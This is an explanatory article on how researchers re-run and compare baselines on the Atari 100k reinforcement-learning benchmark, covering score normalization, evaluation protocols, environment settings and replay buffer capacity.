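# Re-running baselines fairly in sample-efficient reinforcement learning: replay buffer size, numeric precision, seeds and evaluation protocol

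## What sample-efficiency benchmarks measure and why baselines are re-run

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, sample efficiency is how much an algorithm learns from a fixed amount of experience. Researchers measure it by giving every algorithm the same small amount of experience and comparing the final scores. The best-known benchmark of this kind is Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games from the Atari 2600 console. Researchers who propose a new algorithm compare its score with those of existing algorithms, called baselines. Many copy the baseline scores from earlier papers because training is expensive, while others run the baselines again. The two practices can lead to different conclusions about which algorithm is better.

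### Reinforcement learning from stored experience

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment, here a video game. At each step it receives an observation (the screen), chooses an action (a joystick move) and receives a reward, usually the change in the game score. The return is the sum of rewards over one game. Most agents are trained to maximize a discounted return, in which a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training is a search for a policy with a high expected return.

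Q-learning conducts this search through a quantity Q(s, a): the discounted return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. One update uses one transition, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s'. The algorithm computes a target,

target = r + γ · max Q(s', a'), with the maximum over all actions a',

and moves Q(s, a) towards it. Suppose Q(s, a) is 2.0, the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the highest value in the next state is 3.0. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.197. DQN, the 2015 agent from which many later Atari agents descend, uses a neural network to estimate Q from the screen image, and a gradient step on the squared gap between estimate and target replaces the simple step above.

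The update works for any transition, whichever policy produced it, so Q-learning is off-policy. The agent can keep its past transitions in a replay buffer, draw random batches from it and learn from the same transition many times. This reuse matters a lot when the budget is small. DQN makes one update for every four agent steps, while *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) gets its best results with eight updates for every step.

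### Atari 100k

Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), together with an agent, SimPLe. SimPLe learns a video-prediction model of the game and trains its policy mostly inside that model. It collects 6,400 real interactions at the start and 6,400 more in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 102,400 agent steps. Each action repeats for 4 frames, so this is 409,600 frames, or 114 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. Later papers round the budget to 100,000 steps and 400,000 frames, about two hours. The professional tester who set the human reference scores also had about two hours of practice.

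Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games in Atari 100k by keeping those on which either SimPLe or Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, scored better than chance after 100,000 interactions. This favours games where an agent can find rewards quickly. Schwarzer and colleagues later tested their agent on 29 other Atari games and found them significantly harder. A high score on Atari 100k is therefore stronger evidence of fast learning on games where early progress is possible than on games that need long exploration.

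### The human-normalized score

Raw scores from different games cannot go into one average. A good score is about 15 in Pong and tens of thousands in Seaquest. Researchers therefore rescale each score so that a random policy gets 0 and the human reference gets 1:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, the random policy scores 1.7 and the human 30.5. In *From Observations to Events*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 26.9 for the agent DreamerV3, a human-normalized score of (26.9 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 0.875. Their own agent, EASimulus, scored 236.5, or 8.15 after normalization. On Seaquest, where the human scored 42,054.7, EASimulus had a normalized score of only 0.03.

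Papers take the random and human scores as constants from the DQN work of Mnih and colleagues. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for all 26 games and notes that they do not come from its own evaluation runs. These constants correct only for the scale of each game, so scores from different papers look comparable but still reflect any differences in how the teams trained or tested their agents.

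A mean over games is sensitive to a few easy ones. Breakout alone contributes 8.15 / 26 = 0.31 to EASimulus's mean of 1.818. Many recent papers therefore also report the median over games and the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the mean of the middle half of all normalized scores, pooled over games and runs.

### The agents that recur

Seven agents that appear again and again as baselines learn Q-values directly from replayed transitions:

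- Rainbow (2018) combines six improvements to DQN in one agent.
- DER, or Data-Efficient Rainbow (2019), is Rainbow with an update at every step and a few other changed settings.
- OTR, or OTRainbow (2020), is another version of Rainbow with more updates per interaction.
- CURL (2020) adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to recognize two altered views of one image as the same.
- DrQ (2020) trains its Q-function on randomly altered copies of the screen images.
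- SPR (2021) builds on Rainbow and also learns to predict its own internal representation of future states.
- BBF (2023), the agent of Schwarzer and colleagues, extends SPR with a much larger network and periodic partial resets of its parameters.

Five others are world-model agents. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop they share, in which the agent plays and stores the results in a replay buffer, fits a model of the game to the stored data, and then improves its policy on trajectories the model generates.

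- DreamerV3 (2023) uses a recurrent network as its world model and keeps one set of hyperparameters for all tasks.
- STORM (2023) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.
- DIAMOND (2024) generates future screens with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step.
- TWISTER (2025) trains a transformer world model with a contrastive prediction loss.
- Simulus (2025) uses a RetNet, another type of sequence network.

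In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner et al. (2023) tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks without retuning it. DreamerV3 has since become the usual world-model baseline.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The first agent to pass the human reference in both mean and median was EfficientZero, which plans by searching ahead in a learned model. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives its mean as 1.904 in the text and 1.943 in the results table. SimPLe's mean was 0.443. Progress since then is large, as an August 2026 comparison in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) illustrates:

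| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| DrQ | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.280 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.120 | 0.466 | 0.490 |
| STORM | 1.266 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| DIAMOND | 1.459 | 0.373 | 0.641 |
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| The paper's new agent | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |

BBF leads on the mean and the new agent leads on the median and IQM, so their ranking depends on the summary statistic. BBF's mean and median also match those in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) to three decimals. Fresh runs would be very unlikely to produce the same digits, so these numbers are almost certainly copied.

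Peng and colleagues report IQMs for two world-model agents: 0.913 for Simulus, which they trained themselves, and 1.004 for EASimulus. They describe the EASimulus score as the first superhuman IQM for a model-based agent, but their comparison excludes agents with look-ahead search, such as EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues had already credited EfficientZero with an IQM of at least 1.0. EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286.

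The most recent of these results shows how re-running a baseline can change a comparison. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five BBF networks into one agent, MeanQ-BBF. Eight updates per step took more compute than they had, so they trained both MeanQ-BBF and BBF with two. MeanQ-BBF reached an IQM of 0.96 and BBF reached 0.84. MeanQ-BBF would have looked worse than BBF if they had used the copied BBF score of 1.045 instead. There is still no comparison at eight updates per step.

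### Why authors re-run baselines, and in what sense

Researchers disputed the benchmark's baselines almost from the start. Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with a version of Rainbow they had carefully tuned for a budget of one million steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, then adapted Rainbow to the benchmark's smaller budget, producing DER. They made one update per step instead of one per four, raised the length of the multi-step returns from 3 to 20, and started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, without tuning further. DER drew 3.2 million samples from replay, while SimPLe used 15.2 million samples from its model. In a later version of their paper, Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged that the retuned Rainbow agents were on a par with SimPLe, each better on 13 games.

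Kielak drew a stronger conclusion in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020), that most of the recent gains came only from more updates per interaction. The 13–13 tie supports this conclusion for SimPLe, but the conclusion does not extend to later agents, since BBF's IQM is more than five times DER's in the table above. The demand that the baseline get settings suited to the budget has lasted.

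Published scores for the same agent also differ. DreamerV3's mean is 1.120 in the table above, 1.150 in the runs of Peng and colleagues, and 0.9745 in the comparison of Mete and colleagues. Mete and colleagues' Optimistic DreamerV3 reaches 1.527, which is 0.55 above their own baseline but only 0.38 above that of Peng and colleagues. Scores on single games vary far more. For DreamerV3 on Bank Heist, EfficientZero V2 lists 649, Peng and colleagues measured 1,018.9, and *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a new Q-learning agent, lists 398 from the original DreamerV3 paper.

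Papers still copy published baseline results because re-running the baselines can take a lot of compute. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses published numbers for several baselines and also lists training times. One DIAMOND run takes 98 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU, so five runs on each of 26 games would take 12,740 GPU-hours, or about 530 days on a single GPU. STORM takes 7 hours per run, so many more groups could re-run it.

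"Reproducing" a baseline may mean one of three things. An exact repeat uses the same code, settings and random seed, and should return the same number. It confirms that the software still works, but if the original score was lucky, the repeated score will be too. A re-run uses the same code with new randomness, which shows how much scores vary. A re-implementation uses new code written from the paper's description. If it succeeds, the result does not depend on undocumented details of the original program. If it fails, the cause may be a bug in the new code, a detail missing from the paper or a weak original result, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

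The terms for re-running earlier work are unsettled. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) calls work with the original code and data "dependent reproducibility" and re-implementation "independent reproducibility". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) classes rewriting the method from scratch as "replicability". The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability in 2020, according to the survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024). It is therefore safer to check which code was run than to rely on these terms. Peng and colleagues, for instance, used the official code for Simulus but an existing re-implementation of DreamerV3 in a different software framework, so their two baselines carry different risks.

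### Why a small budget makes scores noisy

An agent produces its own training data. If it happens to find a reward early, the updates favor the actions that led there, the agent returns to the same situation, and the replay buffer fills with useful examples. If it misses the reward, it keeps collecting data that contain no reward to learn from. The standard Atari benchmark allows 200 million frames, 500 times the Atari 100k budget, which gives an agent much more time to recover from a bad start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer et al., 2021) names exploration with little data as one reason Atari 100k scores vary so much between runs.

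Freeway is the clearest case. The player scores only after crossing a whole road, and cars push the player back. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced the world-model agent IRIS, a random policy will almost surely never score within the budget. IRIS learned the game after its first few rewards, but only with a special setting for Freeway that made its actions less random. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) also has a special setting for Freeway alone.

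Other agents do not always make this discovery. EfficientZero V2 scores exactly 0.0 on Freeway despite its high mean. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, DIAMOND scores 33.3, DreamerV3 9.5 and their own DreamerV3 variant 0.0. Both DreamerV3 figures are based on five runs. An agent that has learned to cross scores around 30, so one or two successful runs out of five would produce an average near 9.5. A new set of five could easily average 0 or 20.

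The same pattern appears on Bank Heist. In *NASDAQ*, SPR averages 180 over five seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432, or 0.03 to 0.57 in normalized terms. SPR would rank very differently on that game at the two ends of the interval.

Runs that start badly often stay bad. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained one agent with 40 seeds on each of several simulated movement tasks. On a walking task, several runs had not improved after 500 episodes, and most of those did not improve in the next 500 either. Without these failures, the spread between runs was fairly small. SimPLe's results also varied between runs on Atari games. Kaiser and colleagues found that the best of five runs was often far better than the average, and that the best run beat the human reference on six games.

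## What a published score measures: environment settings and scoring rules

Two scores for the same agent can differ because of luck in training or because they were measured under different rules, and papers on Atari 100k do not all follow the same rules. *CURL* (2020), by Laskin, Srinivas and Abbeel, introduced the CURL agent and makes a typical comparison. It reports a median human-normalized score of 0.175 over the 26 games for CURL and 0.161 for DER, the agent CURL extends. This lead of 0.014 could come from a better algorithm, but it could also come from the environment settings, the choice of which score to report, or the reference scores used for normalization. Anyone who re-runs either agent has to settle these points first to know which number the re-run should match.

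### Steps and frames

Papers may use the word "step" for either an agent's decision or an emulator frame, and *CURL* uses it for both. Its Atari budget is 100,000 "interaction steps", which are agent decisions and equal 400,000 "environment steps". Its budget on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, is 100,000 environment steps. If each action in a robot task is repeated k times, the agent makes only 100,000 / k decisions, so "100k" means a different amount of experience on the two benchmarks.

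A larger discrepancy appears in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026), which adds a reward bonus to PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from each fresh batch of experience and then discards it. The agent trained for 10 million steps. The version of the Atari software used already repeats each action for 4 frames, and a wrapper (a layer of code around the environment) repeated each of those 4-frame steps 4 times. Each decision therefore lasted 16 frames, and training took 160 million frames. The published baselines in the main table had 50 million steps of 4 frames, or 200 million frames, so the new agent made a fifth as many decisions but had 80% as much game time. Pham and colleagues state both figures and say that the comparison does not show matched sample efficiency. A reader who assumed the usual 4 frames per step would count 40 million frames for the agent,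 a quarter of the actual number.

Applying the four-frame skip twice in an Atari 100k run would give the agent 1.6 million frames, or about 7.4 hours of play instead of just under two, without causing an error message. The agent would see more of the game but could react only about every 0.27 seconds instead of every 0.07, so the score might go up or down depending on the game. The simplest check is to read the emulator's frame counter at the end of training, which should be near 400,000.

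### Environment settings

Nearly all of this research runs the games on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). The ALE is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always lead to the same game, and an agent can earn a high score by memorizing a good sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues (2018) proposed sticky actions to address this. The emulator repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one, so a memorized sequence soon fails.

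Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that sticky actions drastically affect algorithms that exploit the environment's determinism but do not hurt those that learn more robust policies, such as DQN. Kaiser and colleagues ran their main SimPLe experiments without sticky actions, then retrained the whole system with them. Most of the results were very similar, even without new tuning. Because sticky actions hurt some algorithms much more than others, a comparison in which only one side uses them can favour either agent.

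Papers also differ in which actions they give the agent. The Atari console has 18 possible joystick and button combinations, but many games respond to only a few. Some researchers give the agent all 18, and others give it the minimal set for each game, so it doesn't have to learn which buttons do nothing. For some games, the minimal set also differs between versions of the Atari software. Toromanoff and colleagues mention that this difference caused an attempt to reproduce a Breakout result to fail.

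Scores can also differ because of how lives are handled, since most Atari games give the player several. The DQN and Rainbow papers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, but ended a test episode only when the game was over. Ending training episodes this way teaches the agent to avoid dying, and Machado and colleagues recommend against it because it builds in knowledge about the games. It can also make scores in a training log misleading. Depending on the order of the wrappers, the log may record the return for one life instead of the whole game, which can be several times too small in a game with five lives.

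Scores also depend on how episodes start and how long they can last. In the DQN work, each test episode began with a random number of "no-ops", actions that do nothing, so that the games did not all start identically, and ended after a fixed time even if the agent was still alive. Many papers set this limit at 30 minutes of play, while Machado and colleagues used 5 minutes. In a game such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, so the 30-minute score is about six times the 5-minute score. Toromanoff and colleagues cite a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 that they consider impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

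Papers also prepare the screen image differently. The original image is 210 by 160 pixels. SimPLe works with 105 by 80, while CURL renders the screen at 100 by 100 and cuts out a random square of 84 by 84. Small objects can disappear in such processing. In Battle Zone and Atlantis, SimPLe's video model tended to lose the bullets, which are only a few pixels in size. It is best to keep an agent's image size when re-running it, because the network's layers depend on that size.

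Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a standard called SABER to end these differences. It uses sticky actions with a probability of 0.25, gives the agent all 18 actions and no information about lives, and keeps the same conditions in training and testing. Episodes start from the same state with different random seeds. They may last up to 100 hours, but stop after 5 minutes without reward, because emulator bugs can leave a game such as Battle Zone stuck forever.

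SABER also replaces the usual human reference with the human world record for each game. On the usual scale, the median world record is about 44 times the human reference score. The following table shows Rainbow's scores after 200 million frames, with a random policy at 0% and the world record at 100%.

| Rainbow's settings | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Rainbow paper | 30 min | 4.20% | 24.10% |
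| Recommendations of Machado and colleagues | 5 min | 2.35% | 14.86% |
| Recommendations of Machado and colleagues | 30 min | 2.61% | 17.09% |
| SABER | none | 2.83% | 24.54% |

At the same time limit, the median drops from 4.20% to 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Sticky actions, life loss and the action set all changed together, so the table does not show which one caused the drop. Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own implementation of Rainbow, with one run on most games, so some of the difference may come from the code or from chance. An Atari 100k agent has far less time to memorize a sequence, and the SimPLe check suggests that sticky actions may lower scores less there.

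It makes more sense to re-run an Atari 100k baseline with its published settings before switching to SABER, even though SABER is the better test. A re-run under SABER could not confirm the published score, because the change in settings would itself change the result. If the new comparison uses sticky actions, every agent in it needs a new run with them.

### How researchers test the trained agent

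Papers commonly compute a score in one of two ways. Toromanoff and colleagues average the returns of 100 consecutive training episodes, which needs no separate test. Agarwal and colleagues average the returns of 100 extra episodes that the final agent plays after training. Averaging training episodes works well with 200 million frames but poorly with 100,000 steps. If a game lasts 1,000 steps, the Atari 100k budget contains only 100 episodes, so the average would include the first ones, when the agent was playing almost at random. Atari 100k scores should therefore come from separate test episodes.

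Running more test episodes gives a more precise score for one trained agent. If the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of s, the average of n episodes has a standard deviation of s / √n, which is 0.32 s for 10 episodes and 0.10 s for 100. More test episodes don't reduce the variation between training runs.

Q-learning agents usually follow an ε-greedy rule: they take a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. The standard setting for testing on Atari is ε = 0.001, but the code for DrQ used 0.05. An agent makes 900 decisions in a minute of play, so DrQ took about 45 random actions per minute, compared with about one under the standard setting. In a game such as Breakout, one badly timed random move can lose the ball.

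DrQ's ε also differed during training, falling to 0.1 instead of the standard 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the agent. Their DrQ follows the original code, while their DrQ(ε) uses the standard values in both training and testing. Because both values changed, we can't tell from the difference in scores how much the random test actions alone lowered the score. A row labelled "DrQ" in a later paper might contain either version, so it needs checking before anyone copies it.

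Agents that learn a policy directly have a similar setting, the temperature. SimPLe's network produces a number for each action. Dividing these numbers by a temperature below 1 before turning them into probabilities makes the agent favour its preferred action more strongly. With two actions whose numbers differ by 1, the agent picks the preferred one with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.88 at 0.5. Kaiser and colleagues tested SimPLe at 0.5 because it worked best in most cases, while a temperature of 0, which removes all randomness from the choice of action, was often harmful. Their choice is legitimate, but re-running the same network at a temperature of 1 would test a different policy.

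### The best score and the end-of-training score

The end-of-training score is the average return of the final agent. Some papers instead report the highest score the agent reached during training. According to Agarwal and colleagues, CURL's published scores are the maximum over 10 evaluations during training.

The maximum of several noisy evaluations overestimates the agent's true score on average, even if the agent never changes. Suppose we evaluate an agent ten times, and each result equals its true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that all ten results are less than xσ above the true score is Φ(x)^10, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This implies that the highest result averages about 1.54σ above the true score. If the true score is 0.30 and σ is 0.10, the best of ten evaluations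 would average about 0.454.

| Evaluations to choose from | Average excess of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 8 | 1.42σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |

If the researchers take the maximum within each run, averaging over more runs or games does not remove this error. Averaging partly cancels ordinary noise because some errors are positive and others negative, but here the error is positive in nearly every run. More test episodes do reduce the error, because they reduce σ.

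Real training runs differ from this model because an agent's performance changes during training. An agent usually improves, so its first evaluations rarely give the highest score, and the excess is smaller than if all ten evaluations were equally likely to be the highest. But an agent can also get worse. The maximum is then a peak that the agent later lost, which adds to the excess.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by applying CURL's scoring rule to DER, which raised DER's scores far above those published for CURL. When they scored both agents at the end of training, with 100 runs per agent, the evidence strongly favoured DER. The *CURL* paper had reported a lead of 0.014 for CURL because it compared CURL's best scores with DER's end-of-training scores.

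DER's settings may have contributed to this result. The original code for DER was not available, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote a new implementation, which computed returns over 10 steps instead of the original 20. Their version may be somewhat stronger or weaker than the 2019 agent. The published comparison is still unreliable, because the change of scoring rule alone made a larger difference than the gap between the two agents.

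Agarwal and colleagues also examined SUNRISE, a 2021 agent that trains several Q-networks together. Its published score on each game came from the best of eight hyperparameter configurations, each run three times. They applied the same procedure to DER, using a dummy hyperparameter that has no effect. All eight configurations were therefore the same algorithm, and any gain from choosing the best one came from selection alone. The procedure reproduced much of SUNRISE's advantage over DER.

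If single runs on a game have a standard deviation of σ, the average of three runs has a standard deviation of σ / √3 = 0.58σ, and the best of eight such averages is expected to be 1.42 × 0.58σ = 0.82σ too high. This gain is therefore largest on games where runs differ a lot. SUNRISE may still have a real advantage, though a smaller one than published, since the dummy setting accounted for much of the gap but not necessarily all.

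Agarwal and colleagues argue that training an agent N times and keeping the best copy is a different algorithm from training it once. They are responding to a common defence of reporting the best result, which is that users could do the same in practice. The best of N runs is only one run of this new algorithm, and its outcome is also random, so a fair test would repeat the whole procedure several times.

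The defence is also weak on a benchmark of sample efficiency, because the test games used to find the best copy of the agent are themselves experience. Ten evaluations of ten 1,000-step episodes take 100,000 steps, as many as the entire training budget. A method that uses these test scores to choose its final agent has in effect used twice the permitted data.

A paper may not say whether its published score is from the end of training or the maximum over training, but the learning curve often shows which. A table score close to the last point on the curve is an end-of-training score, and one close to the highest point is probably a maximum. The evaluation code is a better source where it is public. When neither is available, the published score may be either kind, and a re-run with an end-of-training score somewhat below it is not a failed reproduction.

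### Games and reference scores

A summary score depends on which games it includes. Pham and colleagues' agent had a median human-normalized score of 127.5% on 56 Atari games and 148.4% on the 49 games for which all of their baselines had published scores. They put the second figure in the main text because only those 49 games allow a like-for-like comparison, and they warn that the choice of games moves the result by 21 points. Atari 100k has a fixed list of 26 games, so this problem arises there only when a paper reports a subset.

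Even on the same games, a column of baseline scores may not come from a single agent. In the *CURL* paper, Laskin and colleagues noticed that earlier papers gave different scores for SimPLe, and they took the best one for each game. This was generous to the baseline, but it mixed configurations, because Kaiser and colleagues had published several. For 12 of the 26 games, the score in the *CURL* table matches a configuration with less world-model training. For the other 14, it matches the version that Kaiser and colleagues present as SimPLe in their comparison with other agents.

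The effect is clearest in the game Krull, where the main version of SimPLe scored 2,204.8 and the briefly trained one scored 4,539.9. With the reference scores from the *CURL* paper, the mixed column has a mean human-normalized score of 0.443. Other papers give this figure for SimPLe, but no single configuration reached it. The main version alone has a mean of 0.332, and Krull accounts for about three quarters of the difference. Someone who re-ran SimPLe correctly could expect a mean about 0.11 below the published one and might look for a bug that does not exist.

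The reference scores differ between papers as well. The random policy's score on Alien is 227.8 in the usual list, from the DQN work, and 184.8 in the list from Kaiser and colleagues. Feigenbaum and colleagues still use the second list in their 2026 comparison of BBF and MeanQ-BBF, adding a human score for Frostbite that Kaiser and colleagues had left out. The two lists differ most in the random policy's scores on Hero (1,027.0 in the DQN list and 224.6 in the Kaiser list) and Crazy Climber (10,780.5 and 7,339.5).

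On Alien the effect is small. CURL's raw score of 558.2 becomes 0.048 with the first list and 0.054 with the second. On Crazy Climber its raw score of 12,146.5 becomes 0.055 with the first list and 0.169 with the second, about three times as high. CURL played only a little better than the random policy there, so its normalized score depends heavily on which random-policy score is subtracted. A strong agent's score is much less sensitive to this choice. For example, BBF's raw score of 60,966.6 on Crazy Climber becomes 2.00 or 1.88.

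The choice of list also changes the comparison between CURL and DER. Normalizing the raw scores in the *CURL* paper with each list gives these medians:

| Reference scores | CURL | DER | CURL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN list (random score on Alien 227.8) | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.014 |
| Kaiser and colleagues (random score on Alien 184.8) | 0.189 | 0.165 | 0.024 |

The second list increases CURL's lead by about 70%, although both agents' game scores are unchanged. The average scores of strong agents change less. For the BBF runs of Feigenbaum and colleagues, the mean over the 26 games is 1.984 with the DQN list and 1.973 with the other. This difference of about 0.01 is small compared with BBF's lead over most older agents, but it is nearly as large as CURL's claimed lead over DER.

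This problem is easy to fix when papers report raw scores for each game. Those scores do not depend on the reference list, so anyone can use them to renormalize all agents with one list. A mean or median alone is not enough to do this.

### When a published score can stand in for a re-run

Pham and colleagues' experiments show how much a copied baseline can exaggerate a gain. Their main table compares their new agent, at a median of 148.4% over 49 games, with a published PPO score of 82.0%, but the published PPO agent had a smaller image-processing network. In a separate test on ten games, giving PPO their agent's larger network, without the new reward bonus, raised its median from 56.4% to 152.6%.

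Pham and colleagues then compared their agent with PPO using the same network, training budget and seeds. The differences in median were +4.0, −43.2 and +51.1 points in three pairs of runs, an average of +4.0. Most of the apparent 66-point gain in the first comparison may therefore come from the network. The two comparisons cover different sets of games, so subtracting one result from the other gives only a rough estimate. Pham and colleagues base their claims of improvement on the matched comparison.

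A re-run can also underestimate a baseline. The same paper includes a second baseline, self-imitation learning (SIL), in which an agent learns again from its own best past actions. The published SIL agent has a median of 140.0% on the 49 games. Pham and colleagues' version, with the larger network, reached only 64.0% on their ten games, less than half the score of plain PPO with that network. The different games may explain part of this gap. SIL's settings might also not suit the new network, in which case the re-run underestimates what the method can do.

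A re-run that falls far below the published score therefore needs an explanation before it goes into a table. Running the baseline in its original setting first is a good way to look for one. Pham and colleagues did something similar on Crafter, a survival game for testing agents. Their PPO scored 4.775 ± 0.282 over ten seeds, close to the published 4.6 ± 0.3, so their code and settings probably didn't put PPO at a disadvantage there.

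Most papers combine copied and new scores. Feigenbaum and colleagues, for example, list their own five-seed runs of BBF and MeanQ-BBF beside scores for a third agent, MeanQ, copied from its original paper. Their claim that MeanQ-BBF is better than BBF rests on the new runs, so it does not depend on the scoring method in the MeanQ paper. The copied scores are only background, and a reader should check that both figures are end-of-training scores before concluding, for example, that MeanQ is better than BBF on Freeway because it scored 30.4 and BBF scored 24.0.

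*NASDAQ* gives the closely related agents in its comparison the same replay buffer and optimizer and similar network sizes, so that differences in score reflect the algorithms. DreamerV3 is an exception. Its Atari 100k mean of 1.25 comes from a model with about 200 million parameters, 40 times as many as NASDAQ has, while the comparison of training times uses a much smaller DreamerV3. Together, the two results therefore don't show how well DreamerV3 plays for a given amount of computing time.

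Copying a score is defensible if the original paper states the number of frames, the environment settings and the scoring rule, and all of them match the new experiments. The paper should also give raw scores for every game. Scores for individual runs are better, because other researchers can then calculate any summary statistic with its uncertainty. Agarwal and colleagues released such data for Atari 100k, with 100 runs per game for each of six algorithms, all scored at the end of training. A researcher who uses the same settings loses little by taking the DER or SPR scores from this collection, and no small group could produce as many runs.

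Copying a baseline score is also reasonable when the gap is much larger than any of the effects described above. BBF's mean of 2.247 is so far above DER's 0.350 that neither the reference list nor the scoring rule could plausibly reverse their order. Copying is harder to justify when the lead is only a few hundredths, since the choice of reference list alone moved CURL's lead by 0.01.

Baselines need re-running when a paper claims that one particular change caused the improvement. The baseline must then be the same agent without that change, in the same code, and a published score from an older implementation is not a substitute. Re-running is also necessary if the original paper reports a maximum, if its settings are unknown, or if only the new experiments use sticky actions. If the budget doesn't cover every baseline, researchers should re-run the closest competitor first, as Feigenbaum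 and colleagues did. The remaining scores can be copied if the table marks them as copies and names their source.

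## Setting the replay buffer: capacity, age of the data and updates per step

The replay buffer determines which past transitions an agent learns from, so two runs with the same games, number of frames and scoring rule can still train on different data. The settings that matter are the buffer's capacity, the number of gradient updates per agent step and the number of transitions in each update. Researchers often reduce the capacity to save memory, which can lower a baseline's score by about a third in long training runs. In an Atari 100k run, extra capacity usually has no effect, but a buffer that is too small changes the data the agent trains on.

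### Capacity, age and replay ratio

Most replay buffers work like a ring of slots. The agent writes each new transition into the next slot, and once all the slots are full, each new transition overwrites the oldest one. The replay capacity is the number of slots. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, use two more quantities to describe the data in the buffer. The age of a transition is the number of gradient updates since the agent collected it, and the replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per agent step. In a full buffer, the oldest transition entered as many steps ago as the buffer has slots, so

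age of the oldest transition = replay capacity × replay ratio.

DQN keeps 1 million transitions and makes one update every four steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. Once the buffer is full, its oldest transitions are therefore 250,000 updates old, and the current policy might well choose different actions in the same states. Age is only a rough guide to how much the old data differ from the agent's current behaviour, since an agent that keeps returning to the same few policies may have old data that still match it.

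At a fixed replay ratio, a larger buffer holds more varied data. If an agent acts randomly 1% of the time, a buffer of 100,000 transitions contains about 1,000 random actions, and a buffer of 1 million contains about 10,000. But the data in the larger buffer are also older, and older data usually come from worse policies. Whether a larger buffer helps depends on which of these effects is stronger.

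If the agent samples uniformly, buffer capacity does not change how often it reuses each transition on average. In a buffer with N slots, a transition stays for N steps. At each step the agent draws an average of replay ratio × batch size transitions, and each draw has a 1/N chance of picking that transition. N cancels out, so the expected number of draws per transition is replay ratio × batch size. For DQN this is 0.25 × 32 = 8, whether the buffer holds 100,000 transitions or 1 million. The larger buffer spreads the eight draws over a longer period.

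### How capacity affects long training runs

Changing the capacity normally changes the age of the data too. Fedus and colleagues varied the two independently by adjusting the replay ratio. They trained the version of Rainbow in the open-source framework *Dopamine* (2018) on 14 Atari games with sticky actions and three seeds per game. They combined five capacities with four ages of the oldest data and skipped two combinations that would have needed too much experience. The table gives the median percentage change in score across the games, relative to Rainbow's default settings. Bold marks the combinations with the default replay ratio of 0.25.

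| Replay capacity | Oldest data 25,000 updates old | 250,000 updates old | 2.5 million updates old | 25 million updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | **−31.9** | −70.0 | −78.1 | −74.9 |
| 316,228 | +12.4 | −57.4 | −73.9 | −76.6 |
| 1 million | +16.9 | **0.0** | −56.8 | −77.4 |
| 3.16 million | not run | +13.0 | −16.7 | −72.1 |
| 10 million | not run | +18.3 | **+28.7** | −54.6 |

The bold numbers show the effect of changing only the capacity setting in Rainbow's code. A buffer a tenth of the usual size lowered the score by 31.9%, and one ten times the usual size raised it by 28.7%. Three seeds per game are few, but the trend is unlikely to be due to chance, because the score rises with every increase in capacity in three of the four age columns.

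The rest of the table is harder to interpret for sample efficiency. Fedus and colleagues gave every agent the same number of updates, so agents with different replay ratios collected different amounts of experience. The agent with 1 million slots and data at most 25,000 updates old had a replay ratio of 0.025. It played ten times as long as the default agent, so its 16.9% gain may come partly from the extra experience.

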